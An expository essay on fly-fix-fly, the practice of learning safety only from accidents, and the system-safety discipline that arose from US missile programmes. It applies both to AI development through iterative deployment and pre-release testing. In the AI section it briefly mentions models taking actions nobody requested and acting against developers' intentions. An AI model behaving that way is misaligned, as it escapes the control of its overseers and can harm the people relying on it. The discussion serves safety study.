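# Fly-fix-fly and its critics: safety engineering on learning only from observed failures

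## What fly-fix-fly is and what its critics object to

Fly-fix-fly is the practice of making a system safe by operating it, investigating its accidents, correcting the causes found, and operating it again. The name comes from early aviation, but engineers in many industries work this way. In the 1950s and 1960s, engineers on American missile, nuclear weapon and space programmes concluded that the method was not enough for systems whose first accident could be a catastrophe. They developed a separate discipline, system safety, in which engineers look for hazards from the first design stage and remove or control them before they cause an accident. Researchers now make a similar argument to developers of artificial intelligence (AI), who improve their systems with each release and correct misbehaviour as it turns up.

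### The phrase and its terms

Vincoli (2014), in *Basic Guide to System Safety*, gives the usual account of how fly-fix-fly began. Designers designed an aircraft with the technology they had, and pilots flew it until problems developed or it crashed. If investigators blamed the design and not the pilot, engineers corrected the design and the aircraft flew again. Vincoli thinks "safety-by-accident" is a more accurate name, but he grants that the method worked well for the slow, low-flying aircraft of wood, wire and cloth.

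Braman (2018), in *History of System Safety*, tells the same story as the textbook chapter *The History of System Safety*, in nearly the same words. None of these accounts dates the first use of the phrase, and Vincoli takes it from books published in 1983 and 1991. All of them come from the discipline that set out to replace the method, so they may overstate how much the industry simply waited for crashes. According to the textbook chapter, designers before the 1940s did try to control the obvious hazards in the initial design, and left the rest to trial and error.

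The accounts differ on what starts the loop. For Braman it is a crash, while for Vincoli it is any problem that develops, with a crash as the worst case. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has written much of the modern criticism, takes the narrow view. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she equates fly-fix-fly with learning from accidents or major losses. *The Fly-Fix-Fly Antipattern for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), a blog post about self-driving cars, uses the phrase for fixing every problem that comes up on the road. A critic who means crashes and a defender who means every small fault can easily misunderstand each other.

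A car on a motorway can illustrate four terms used in safety engineering: accident, hazard, failure and near miss. An accident, or loss, is an event that causes harm its stakeholders find unacceptable, such as the car running into the one ahead. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to an accident under some conditions in its surroundings. Following too closely to stop in time is a hazard, but it leads to an accident only if the car ahead brakes hard. A failure occurs when a component does not do what its specification requires, as when a brake delivers less force than its maker specified. A near miss is an event that could have become an accident but did not, as when the car ahead brakes and the driver avoids it by swerving into an empty lane.

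An accident can happen without a failure. Leveson points out that if a driver brakes too late, the brakes have not failed, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance.

Engineers disagree about how broadly to define "hazard". The US Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000) defines it as any real or potential condition that can cause injury, damage or loss. Leveson objects that almost every state of a system would then qualify. Any aircraft in the air could crash, for example, but the designers of an air traffic control system cannot keep planes on the ground. She reserves the word for states that the system should never be in, such as two aircraft closer together than the minimum separation. Her definition helps people learn before anyone dies, because controllers can count violations of minimum separation without waiting for a collision.

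### The loop in five steps

The loop runs: operate, observe an accident, diagnose it, fix the cause, operate again. Each step works only under certain conditions.

People can learn from operating a system only if they can tolerate its first accident. *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) reports that the US Department of Defense, partly because of a series of missile explosions, came to see fly-fix-fly as too costly in general and unacceptable for nuclear weapons. The system must also run long enough, and in conditions close enough to those of later use, for its faults to appear.

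Someone then has to observe the accident and connect it with the system. This is easy when an aircraft crashes but much harder with a medicine. Leveson lists the unknown side effects of drugs among the newer hazards, and such effects can harm many people before any doctor suspects the drug.

Diagnosing a crash is harder still. In 1912 a Flanders F4 monoplane took off from Brooklands in England, flew two circuits, side-slipped, stalled and fell from 200 feet, killing the pilot and his passenger. A committee of the Royal Aero Club investigated and blamed pilot error. *Predicting and Preventing the Next Accident*, a British paper on defence aviation, identifies this as Britain's first recorded air accident investigation. Between 1952 and 1966 the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft and 8,547 people. According to Leveson, pilots still got most of the blame, although many flight engineers in industry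 did not believe the cause was so simple. In the loop as Vincoli describes it, a finding of pilot error leaves the designer with nothing more to do, so the aircraft goes back into service unchanged.

Investigators also need a theory of how the machine works to learn much from its accidents. High-pressure steam engines exploded often in the early nineteenth century, so engineers had many accidents to study. They added safety devices, but these did not solve the problem. According to Leveson, nobody understood how pressure built up in a boiler or what corrosion did to it until well after the middle of the century.

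A fix has to remove the cause without creating a new hazard. Regulators now require most commercial aircraft to carry TCAS, a device that warns pilots of other traffic and helps them avoid a collision. Its designers had to consider that TCAS might itself contribute to a near-collision, lead a pilot to fly into the ground or interfere with air traffic control. Fixes also cost money, and they cost more once the machine has been built. The Air Force Safety Agency conservatively estimates that 66 safety changes to the F-14 fighter between 1973 and 1982 cost at least $110 million. When a fix works, engineers can write it into standards, codes of practice and regulations so that other designers benefit from it.

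Returning a system to use after a fix is helpful only if that system, or its successor, is similar enough to the old one for the lesson to apply. Rapid technical change makes this less likely. Leveson estimates that a basic discovery once took about thirty years to become a commercial product but now takes two or three, and that the product may be obsolete in five. Fixes can also make the system too different. According to *The Fly-Fix-Fly Antipattern for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, the approach works best when a rigorously engineered system is nearly perfect to begin with and the fixes do not change it substantially. If a system is half-finished and changes with every repair, its earlier record stops being valid evidence about the current version.

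### Accidents, near misses and tests

People who talk of "learning from experience" often don't distinguish between accidents in service, near misses and deliberate tests. An accident in service gives the firmest evidence, because it shows that the harm can happen and usually leaves something to examine, but that evidence comes only after the harm has happened.

A near miss can have most of the same causes as a fatal accident without killing anyone. It leaves no wreckage, so investigators depend on the people who were there to report it, and those people may have made the mistake. As early as 1951, Jerome Lederer, the aviation engineer who led the Flight Safety Foundation and later ran safety at NASA, proposed a place where staff could "confess without being ridiculed or punished", according to the foundation.

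In a deliberate test, engineers put the system under conditions they choose before anyone depends on it. Tests are the least expensive of these ways to learn, and the only one available before the first release, but testers can try only the situations they think of. Leveson argues that engineers could once test a design thoroughly enough to remove its errors before use, but that modern high-technology systems have become too complex for that.

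The critics mainly object to reliance on accidents in service. Leveson still wants engineers to learn from accidents. In the white paper she calls learning from experience essential in all of engineering and allows that fly-fix-fly did reduce repeat accidents with identical causes. But she argues that change now often outruns experience, so engineers lack proven designs when they need them. According to the later book, learning from losses "needs to be supplemented" by more effort to prevent the first one. In *An Introduction to System Safety*, an article for NASA's magazine *ASK*, Leveson describes analysis as something engineers do in addition to learning from the past.

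A launch in April 1999 shows the danger of relying on past problems to identify risks. A Titan IV rocket with a Centaur upper stage left a Milstar military communications satellite in a useless orbit because someone had typed a constant in the flight software as −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476. The satellite cost about $800 million and the launcher another $433 million. Leveson writes that the programme's risk analysis had considered only the problems of previous launches, and it rated the generation of software constants as low risk because that step had never caused trouble.

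The critics want to add hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways a system could reach a hazardous state. In an example from the Air Force Safety Agency, a safety engineer working on the PAVE LOW helicopter found that a loss of voltage in one radar circuit would command the aircraft to fly at zero altitude, with no warning to the pilot. He knew that the RF-4C and the A-7D used the same system, so he alerted their programmes. All three aircraft stayed off certain low-level missions until engineers had corrected the fault. The agency is blunter than Leveson and declares that "identify-analyze-control" has replaced fly-fix-fly. But "replaced" is too strong even for the agency's own practice, because it also counts the use of lessons from other systems among the objectives of a safety programme.

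The benefits of prevention are hard to prove. William Stieglitz, one of its earliest advocates, argued in 1946 that manufacturers must build safety into aircraft just as they build in performance and structural strength, but he conceded in the same paper that when an accident does not occur, nobody can prove that a particular design feature prevented it. The agency's own statistics have this problem too. Up to 1981 the Navy's F-4 fighter, which had no formal system safety programme, suffered 9.52 material-failure accidents per 100,000 flight hours, while the F-14, whose airframe did have such a programme, suffered 5.77. The agency accepts that this does not prove the programme's merit, because the two aircraft also differed in technology, contractors and operating environment. A crash investigator who can show a budget committee a broken part has a far easier case to make, which probably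 explains some of fly-fix-fly's persistence.

### The same loop in AI

Most of the current argument about AI concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Engineers train these models rather than writing their behaviour line by line. They run enormous amounts of text through a model and adjust its internal numbers until it predicts the text well, then train it further on examples of the answers they want. Next they test it with standard tasks and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. If the results satisfy the company, it releases the model.

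Users then use the model in ways the testers never tried, and some of its output turns out to be false, offensive or dangerous. A model with access to a computer may also take actions that nobody requested. The company gathers complaints and usage records and tries to work out what went wrong. It retrains the model or adds safeguards, such as a filter that blocks certain requests, and later releases the next model. In AI, alignment means making systems behave as intended, and iterative alignment means doing so by testing successive models, finding misbehaviour and correcting training and safeguards.

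OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has adopted the loop as a principle, which it calls iterative deployment. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI explains that it used to expect artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI with the breadth of human ability) to arrive in a single jump. On that view, the only way to practise for its arrival was to treat existing systems with outsized caution, so OpenAI at first held back its language model GPT-2. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and concludes that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. That conclusion depends on the fifth step of the loop, and it holds to the extent that each system resembles the one before.

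AI developers propose to look for problems before they cause disasters. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describe several largely independent lines of defence meant to catch early signs of misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. They list audits of the model's internal workings, red-teaming and monitoring soon after release. These are mostly tests and a search for near misses, so the complaint about relying on accidents in service applies to them only partly. The computer scientists Bloomfield and Rushby make a different complaint, that testing is not enough for AI or any other system that people must be able to depend on. They hold that engineers must also understand how the system works and how it can fail, and be able to explain why it has the properties on which safety depends.

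Some of the people most worried about AI accept that the fly-fix-fly loop often works. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, an essay on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, assumes that iterative design works well in most fields. It argues that humanity probably survives AI if people can see the problems and keep correcting them, so the cases that deserve the most work are those in which the loop breaks, for instance because capabilities jump suddenly. Leveson and OpenAI could both accept that much. They and others disagree about when the loop is good enough, for aircraft and missiles as well as for AI models.

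## Why the US missile programmes gave up fly-fix-fly

The US Air Force relied on fly-fix-fly for decades, until its ballistic missiles made it look for an alternative. Safety engineers describe this change as the origin of their profession, and their accounts usually centre on a series of missile explosions. The explosions happened, but some of the story does not fit the dates.

### Aircraft losses and pilot error

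Between 1952 and 1966, the Air Force lost more than one aircraft a day on average, and the dead included 3,822 pilots, according to Leveson. In the mid-1950s it had more than ten serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours, and the Air Force Safety Agency puts the annual loss at around $100 million. Because pilots took most of the blame, designers learned little from the crashes.

The engineers who objected wanted to keep accident investigation but get its findings to designers sooner. In January 1946 Amos Wood presented a paper to the Institute of Aeronautical Sciences calling for analysis before accidents as well as after them. "Applying Lessons Learned from Accident Investigations to Design Through a Systems Safety Concept", which the aviation safety pioneer C. O. Miller presented at a Flight Safety Foundation seminar in 1954, may contain the first use of the term "system safety". As its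 title shows, the new idea began as a better way of using accidents. The Air Force started holding safety conferences with industry around the same time, but these dealt with propulsion, electrical systems and flight controls separately. Leveson notes that the Air Force did not yet treat safety as a problem of the whole system.

### Atlas and Titan

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) carries a nuclear warhead to another continent and has no crew. The Air Force developed its first two, Atlas and Titan, in the 1950s under intense political pressure. They blew up often, and investigators traced a large share of the early losses to flaws in design, operations and management.

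Atlas and Titan I missiles burned kerosene with liquid oxygen, which is so cold (minus 297 degrees Fahrenheit) that it soon boils away. Simpson (2006), in *LOX and RP-1*, an article for fellow veterans of the missile force, describes how crews handled the two models that stood in underground silos, Atlas F and Titan I. The kerosene stayed on board, and on a launch order the crew pumped in the oxygen, which took up to ten minutes. An elevator then raised the full missile and its platform, together weighing over 550,000 pounds, more than a hundred feet to the surface. If the crew did not fire, they had to lower the missile fairly soon and drain it.

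The Air Force was also in a hurry. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it developed all its ballistic missiles by "concurrency", which meant working on the parts of a weapon system at the same time. The civil engineering paper *Titan ICBM Hardened Facilities* explains that contractors had to design the silos and begin building them before the missile was fully developed. A fault in how the missile and silo worked together might therefore appear only after the silo's concrete had set.

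Nobody had the specific job of looking for such faults. Each designer, manager and engineer was responsible for the safety of their own part, and many problems at the boundaries between parts went unnoticed until something blew up. Some were very simple. An Air Force manual that Leveson quotes lists reversed gyroscopes and reversed electrical plugs among the causes of failed launches.

Engineers using fly-fix-fly also had trouble diagnosing failures. The Space Review's *Launch failures* describes an early Atlas D that exploded at lift-off at Cape Canaveral and wrecked its launch pad. The engineers who rebuilt the pad left out a duct that had carried away the turbopump's exhaust, because that exhaust was tiny compared with the flame of the main engines. The next Atlas blew up just after ignition. Rocketdyne analysed the failure and concluded that one or two per cent of engines simply blew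 up that way. Crews cleared the wreckage and put up another Atlas, which blew up in the same way.

Investigators found only after the loss of two missiles that the pump's fuel-rich exhaust was hitting the water that flooded the pad before each launch. The reaction produced hydrogen, which rose into the engines and exploded. Engineers put the duct back, and the next Atlas flew. Fly-fix-fly did find the cause, but the problem had come from an earlier repair.

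Lessons also spread slowly between companies. The Air Force's Directorate of Aerospace Safety, which circulated short summaries of missile design failures, attributed this to rapidly changing technology and the large number of firms.

### The silo elevator

Safety engineers like to retell an accident involving a silo elevator. According to the Air Force manual, the designers of the elevator's counterweights had considered only raising a fuelled missile to fire it, and not that a crew might need to bring one back down. The first time a crew tried this, the drive mechanism held until the last five feet, and then the missile dropped. The explosion turned the 40-foot-wide silo into a hole about 100 feet wide.

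The elevator could go up or down, with or without a full missile, so the designers had four cases to check. They checked only raising a full missile, which a launch in war would require. In peacetime, crews tested the missiles by filling them, raising them, simulating a launch and lowering them again. They were therefore routinely lowering full missiles, which nobody had examined. Someone assigned to list everything the elevator would have to do, as hazard analysis requires, could have found the problem on paper.

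Leveson calls this an Atlas F accident, but the missile was probably a Titan I. None of the four Atlas F explosions in silos happened this way, whereas Simpson describes a Titan I at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California that was being lowered into its silo after a test when it fell to the bottom and exploded. The Cape Canaveral Space Force Museum's *VAFB Operational Silo Test Facility (OSTF)* dates that loss to 3 December 1960, seven weeks after the missile was installed.

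Simpson attributes the accident to a failed component, the elevator's braking unit, while the manual attributes it to the design. Both could be right if the brake was adequate for every load except one that nobody had planned for, but the two accounts aren't enough to decide. A defender of fly-fix-fly could also argue that the test served its purpose, since the site was built to check that the ground equipment worked together and nobody was hurt. But the test destroyed the site, and the Air Force never repaired it.

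### Four Atlas F explosions

Within 18 months of the Atlas F fleet becoming operational, four of its 71 missiles blew up in their silos. Simpson took the details from Senate hearings in the summer of 1964. The explosions killed no one. All four happened during propellant loading exercises, in which a crew removed the warhead, filled the missile and rehearsed a launch.

The first was on 1 June 1963 at Walker Air Force Base in New Mexico. A fire started while the oxygen was draining from the missile after a successful exercise. Investigators could not determine whether contaminated oxygen or broken bolts in a filter had caused it. The Air Force began sampling the oxygen before each exercise.

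The second, at another Walker silo on 13 February 1964, started with a fuel leak. The squadron commander ordered the crew to shut down the "nonessential" electrical circuit. That circuit ran the main exhaust fan, the pump for the fire-fighting system and the pumps that cooled the diesel generators. A generator overheated and ignited the fuel vapour. The fire burned control wiring, which opened a valve that released the liquid oxygen. Investigators faulted the commander, the wiring panel and the fuel drain line. Engineers then designed a valve to prevent the leak.

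On 9 March 1964, at a third Walker silo, the elevator stopped after three feet. The crew kept the missile's oxygen vent closed because the silo already contained too much oxygen. Pressure built up until the vent opened by itself and sprayed liquid oxygen onto the wire ropes supporting the platform. The ropes broke, the missile dropped three feet, and the wall between its fuel and oxygen tanks ruptured. Investigators attributed the accident to the crew's error of judgement, although the silo's design allowed the vent to spray the ropes.

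The fourth explosion, on 14 May 1964, destroyed a silo at Altus Air Force Base in Oklahoma. The contractor had just finished work there under a programme meant to fix the missile's early shortcomings. The most likely cause was a misaligned connection in the oxygen line. The contractor had noticed alignment problems during that work and recorded them as corrected.

Each explosion started differently, so the correction made after one did nothing to prevent the next. Testing the oxygen for contamination would not stop a fuel leak, and a better fuel valve would not free a stuck elevator. Leveson concedes that fly-fix-fly reduces repeat accidents with identical causes. That may well be true here, but preventing repeats would not have saved the other silos. Each silo held 18,600 gallons of liquid oxygen close to 12,000 gallons of kerosene in an enclosed shaft, and no correction removed that hazard.

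The Air Force also recreated the hazard regularly. Later in 1963, it began requiring an exercise on every missile at least every 90 days, or about 280 exercises a year across the fleet. If even one in a hundred had ended in an explosion, the fleet would have lost nearly three silos a year.

According to the reports, investigators blamed the people in the control room in two of the four cases. This also weakens one part of the usual story, that missiles forced investigators to look at design because there were no pilots to blame.

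### What replaced the loop

Lewis and Haug, in *The System Safety Handbook*, think that silo accidents before Minuteman, the solid-fuel missile that followed Atlas and Titan, "probably" provided part of the incentive for system safety. The Atlas F explosions came too late to have contributed. The Air Force's missile division had opened a system safety office in July 1960, and it published the first system safety specification for missiles in April 1962, fourteen months before the first Atlas F blew up. A Minuteman study group on flexibility and safety had also submitted the Air Force Ballistic Systems Division's *Report on Minuteman Flexibility and Study Group* in September 1961. The Titan I accident of December 1960 and the many earlier explosions on launch pads are better candidates.

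The 1962 specification, BSD Exhibit 62-41, required contractors to search a missile's design systematically for hazards, classify them, and deal with each in a set order of preference. Designers should first try to minimise the hazard through the design itself, then add safety devices, then warning devices, and rely on special procedures only as a last resort. This reversed the practice of blaming operators, because it treated careful operation as the weakest protection. In the autumn of 1962 the director of the Minuteman programme made system safety a contract deliverable, with a written plan that the Air Force could refuse to approve.

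Engineers had few techniques for this work at first. Bell Telephone Laboratories developed one of the most important, fault tree analysis, for the Air Force in 1962. The analyst starts with an event that must not happen, such as a launch that nobody ordered, and works backwards through its possible causes, joining them with an "or" gate if any one would be enough and an "and" gate if all must occur together.

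The tree also lets engineers estimate the probability of an accident. If causes are independent, the probabilities under an "and" gate multiply, while small probabilities under an "or" gate roughly add. Suppose that a false launch requires two switches to close wrongly, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so in a year. The chance of both is 1 in a million. If a single short circuit, with a chance of 1 in 100,000, can also close both switches, the total rises to about 11 in a million. Nearly all of that comes from the short circuit, so separating the wiring would reduce the risk far more than buying better switches. The calculation covers only the causes that the analyst thought of, but an analyst who starts from "the loaded missile falls" is more likely to think of the trip down than one who checks the elevator part by part.

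In 1963 the Air Force extended the requirement to aircraft, spacecraft and electronic systems. The Army adopted system safety because it was losing so many people in helicopter accidents. The Navy followed, although its submarine reactor programme kept its own methods. In 1966 the Defense Department issued a directive requiring a system safety programme in every development or modification contract.

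MIL-STD-882, the standard that engineers still cite, followed in the summer of 1969. It applied to all the services and covered a system's whole life. A 1977 revision added the probability of each hazard as a consideration alongside its severity, and made formal acceptance of risk part of the process. In the 1990s the Defense Department cut back its military standards, and Leveson considers the version of MIL-STD-882 it later readopted "watered-down".

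NASA adopted system safety after a fire in the Apollo 1 spacecraft killed three astronauts at Cape Kennedy in 1967. Until then its safety work had concentrated on industrial workers. After the fire, NASA commissioned General Electric and others to develop new policies and procedures, and hired Jerome Lederer to run safety for manned flight. Lederer based much of the programme on the Air Force's, and many of the same engineers and companies worked on both. NASA published its own system safety manual in 1970. The Air Force had been requiring this kind of analysis from its missile contractors for almost five years before the fire, so NASA could have learned from that work instead of from its own accident.

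### Why the Air Force retired Atlas F

Leveson, citing a 1971 textbook by William Rogers, writes that investigations of the missile losses found serious safety deficiencies, and that correcting them would have cost so much that the Air Force decided to retire the entire weapon system and speed up the deployment of Minuteman. If so, fly-fix-fly had left deficiencies that would have cost more to fix than the missile was worth.

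But the Air Force had planned to replace Atlas long before the explosions. *ICBM Force Objectives*, a planning document from February 1958, calls Atlas and Titan expensive and complex and forecasts that Minuteman, a simpler, cheaper solid-fuel missile, will begin replacing them in 1963. The Air Force handed its first two flights of Minuteman missiles over to the operational command on 11 December 1962, nearly six months before the first Atlas F explosion.

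Historians of the missile force also give cost and readiness as the reasons. Stumpf (2025), in *Journal of the Air Force Historical Foundation*, writes that solid propellant allowed an almost instant response and cost much less to maintain. An official U.S. Space Force history describes the Atlas and Titan I missiles retired by the end of 1965 as "less efficient, and less economical". Senior officials debated the size of the force. Wheeler, in *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff*, worried that a smaller Minuteman force, combined with the loss of many Atlas and Titan missiles, would erode American superiority over the Soviet Union.

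Some evidence supports Leveson. According to Simpson, the Air Force was already scheduling the older Atlas models and Titan I for retirement at the time of the 1964 hearings, but expected to keep Atlas F for some time. Shortly afterwards it announced that it would retire them all by mid-1965. Some people at the time said the explosions were a factor. The explosions may have hastened Atlas F's retirement, but they do not explain why the Air Force wanted Minuteman or why it retired the other models at the same time.

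The Air Force was evidently willing to keep a dangerous missile in service if it was ready to fire. Titan II's liquid propellants could stay in the missile, and Stumpf describes its response time as comparable to Minuteman's. The Atlas F explosions killed nobody, but a fire in a Titan II silo near Searcy, Arkansas, killed 53 workers in August 1965. The Air Force still had Titan II in service fifteen years later.

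### Propellant and discipline

Minuteman had both a new propellant and a formal safety programme, so it is impossible to tell from its record how much each contributed. The propellant alone should have prevented accidents like the four at Walker and Altus, which all involved liquid oxygen, because a solid-fuel missile has no liquid oxygen to load, vent or drain. Choosing solid fuel fits the specification's first preference, which was to remove hazards through design, but the Air Force had chosen it for cost and simplicity at least four years before the specification appeared.

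The Air Force's aircraft accident record does not settle the question either. The accident rate fell from more than ten per 100,000 flight hours to fewer than two over the thirty years to the late 1980s, but aircraft, engines and training all changed in that time.

The best evidence for the discipline comes from hazards that engineers found in time. On a modification to the B-52 bomber, a safety engineer noticed that if the front lugs holding a cruise missile retracted and the rear ones did not, parts of the mounting would tear away with the missile and severely damage the wing. On the F-18 fighter, another engineer persuaded the programme not to raise the temperature of a hot-air duct, which would have increased the risk of fire. These examples come from the Air Force Safety Agency, which had an interest in choosing good ones, and they do not show how many hazards the engineers missed.

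The missile programmes certainly missed some hazards, or failed to control them. According to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas, investigators of the 1965 Searcy fire found that a welder had struck a hydraulic line with his welding rod and the escaping fluid had caught fire. They attributed the disaster to human error, but also cited poor ventilation, an elevator without its own power supply and the lack of other exits. Time's *Toll of a Titan* reported that the men's only way up was a ladder, where two became wedged together and blocked those behind.

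On 18 September 1980 an airman doing maintenance on a Titan II at Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a wrench socket, which fell about 80 feet and pierced the missile's fuel tank. Fuel leaked through the night, and the missile exploded the next morning (SlashGear, *How One Accident Blew Up A Nuclear Missile Silo In Arkansas*). The blast threw off the silo's 740-ton door and killed one airman. The warhead landed in a ditch 700 yards away, according to Radio Diaries, and did not go off.

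Neither accident is a clean test of system safety. The first Titan II unit became operational in June 1963, so engineers had done most of the design work before the Air Force had a system safety specification. Still, by 1980 the Defense Department had required system safety for fourteen years, and a dropped tool is an obvious hazard to consider when planning work beside a fuel tank. A shield below the work platform would have prevented the leak, as would replacing the Titan II with a solid-fuel missile, which the Air Force might have preferred.

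A Minuteman accident on 5 December 1964 is harder to excuse. Two airmen at Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota were repairing a silo's security system when a small rocket below the re-entry vehicle, the part of the missile that carries the warhead, fired unexpectedly. The vehicle fell about 75 feet to the silo floor. The impact tore out its batteries, cutting its power, and the safety devices operated. The Broken Arrow Project's *December 5, 1964* gives the military's account. Leveson defines system safety as preventing foreseeable accidents and minimising the results of unforeseen ones. The Minuteman programme did not prevent this accident, but the damage was limited to the missile.

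## When learning from accidents works, and what an accident-free record proves

The missile programmes could not rely on fly-fix-fly, but it has worked well in some other industries. Leveson calls it "very effective" in commercial aviation and nuclear power, because the basic designs in both change extremely slowly. An airline that learns why one aircraft crashed usually has many more of the same type in service, so it can apply the lesson to them.

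### Where the loop worked

Both industries take other precautions besides fly-fix-fly. Airliner designers identify hazards, trace them to particular components, and give those components reliability targets that together meet the regulator's limit for the whole aircraft. They also add backups, and use fly-fix-fly to correct problems that get past these measures. Nuclear engineers build several independent barriers against an accident, and no single failure of an active component may disable any of them. Operators can also shut a reactor down when something goes wrong, whereas a pilot cannot stop an aircraft in mid-air. Governments regulate both industries tightly. These precautions make it hard to say how much learning from accidents has contributed to safety, and Leveson's white paper gives no accident rates for either industry.

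Better evidence comes from the times when aircraft did change. Manufacturers introduced fly-by-wire, in which computers pass the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, and glass cockpits, in which screens replace dials. According to Leveson, accident rates rose on these aircraft and pilots began making different types of errors. We would expect this if the old lessons had stayed useful because designs were stable.

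A stable design doesn't guarantee that anyone learns from it. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, Herman Dieckamp, the president of the utility that ran it, said inadequacies in the "experience feedback loop" had contributed significantly to making the plant vulnerable.

Air traffic control and aircraft carriers also have good safety records, which some sociologists attribute to the attitudes and habits of the people who work there. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) gives more of the credit to the technology. The staff knew almost everything technical about their work, which hardly changed. Air traffic control had stayed essentially the same for 30 years, and carriers had seen only a few major changes in nearly 75. But air traffic control stayed the same because nobody had managed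 to introduce new technology successfully and safely, and the result was potential gridlock in the skies. A company that has to innovate to survive cannot copy this approach.

### Five conditions

The steps of the loop, the missiles and these cases point to five conditions for learning from accidents: a stable design, accidents with tolerable harm, enough accidents to learn from, causes that investigators can find, and time to apply a fix before the next accident.

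Some of these conditions conflict. Engineers need enough accidents to study, but people will tolerate many accidents only if each one is small. As an industry becomes safer, it also has fewer accidents to learn from. Leveson (2004) argues in *A new accident model for engineering safer systems* that people are becoming less willing to tolerate even one accident, because systems cost more and can do more damage. A spacecraft may take ten years and up to a billion dollars to build, so engineers who find out why it failed may not have another one to fix.

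The time available for a fix depends on how heavily people use the system. Suppose a fault causes one crash in every 100,000 flights, and a fleet makes 200,000 flights a year. If engineers need 18 months to find the fault and refit every aircraft, they should expect three more crashes before they finish. If the fleet is ten times larger, they should expect thirty. Fast growth therefore produces evidence sooner but leads to more crashes during a slow repair.

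Atlas F met few of these conditions. Its four silo explosions each started differently, so one fix was no help against the next explosion.

### The rule of three

Statisticians can calculate how much evidence an accident-free record provides that a system is safe, but operators often treat such a record as proof.

Suppose a system has completed n independent trials, such as flights, and each has the same unknown probability p of an accident. The probability of completing all n without an accident is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long clean record would be a remarkable piece of luck. The usual convention is to rule out any value of p that would produce such a record less than 5 per cent of the time. The boundary is where

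(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the 95 per cent upper bound on the accident rate after 1,000 flights without an accident is about 3 in 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, but the record alone can't show that. At 99 per cent confidence, the upper bound is about 4.6 in 1,000.

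By the same rule, engineers need three million trials without an accident to show that an accident rate is below one in a million. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give the same ratio for industrial safety software. If a function must fail less than once in ten million hours, its record must include 30 million hours without a failure.

They also warn engineers against using the formula without checking its assumptions. They imagine a client who wants to run safety software on an existing operating system and has logs of about 100 million hours without a failure, more than the formula requires. But the formula assumes that future inputs will follow exactly the same distribution as past ones. The client cannot show this, because the order and timing of everything an operating system receives between start-up and shut-down will hardly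 ever repeat.

A small difference in use can matter a lot. Some software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The maker's records may not show this, because nobody counts maintenance as ordinary use. If a customer's equipment occasionally sends that combination, the software will fail despite its perfect record. Ladkin and Littlewood also require that somebody detected every past failure, since unnoticed failures can make a record look clean.

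### Self-driving cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the American research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars, treating each mile as a trial. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars are no more deadly, a developer would need 3 divided by that rate, or about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

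Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by then and had killed nobody. By the rule of three, that record rules out only death rates above about 230 per 100 million miles, which is more than 200 times the human rate.

The 275 million miles are also a minimum, which applies only if no one dies. With one death, the same method would require about 435 million miles in total. To measure the death rate to within 20 per cent, a developer would need to see about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles. Showing that the cars are 20 per cent safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, and showing that they are 5 per cent safer would take 215 billion, because smaller differences take more miles to detect.

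Road testing does work for more frequent harms. Reported crashes are far more common than deaths, so 1.6 million miles without one would show that a car crashes no more often than human drivers do. Kalra and Paddock's hundred cars could drive that far in a month.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2025) objects that Kalra and Paddock's fleet of 100 cars is arbitrary. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day for 250 days a year, they would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years instead of 400. His arithmetic is right, and the same fleet would cover 275 million miles in about five months. But Kalra and Paddock were asking whether developers could prove safety before selling the cars. A fleet of 100,000 is a product already in use, and if it were as deadly as human drivers, about 96 people would die over the 8.8 billion miles.

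### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation often sets much stricter targets. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered flight software allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this target would fail on average once in ten billion hours. Testers would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

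Even a looser target of one failure in a billion hours is impractical to demonstrate, because it requires three billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years to accumulate them.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then asked whether engineers could reach the target sooner by repairing each fault as they found it, which amounts to fly-fix-fly in a laboratory. They used data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input was 98 per cent after the first repair and 0.26 per cent after the third. The next three repairs reduced it only to 0.08 per cent. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to these results and extended it to the target, assuming that the software took ten inputs a second. By this estimate, engineers would have to remove 23 faults, and the last one would take about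 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs, the time to find the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Test-and-repair works very well at first but very slowly near the end, because common faults appear first and every repair leaves behind faults that are rarer on average. A fault that causes one failure in a million trials takes about a million trials to find. This pattern doesn't depend on the curve, which is fitted to only six points and isn't a reliable forecast for hundreds of thousands of years.

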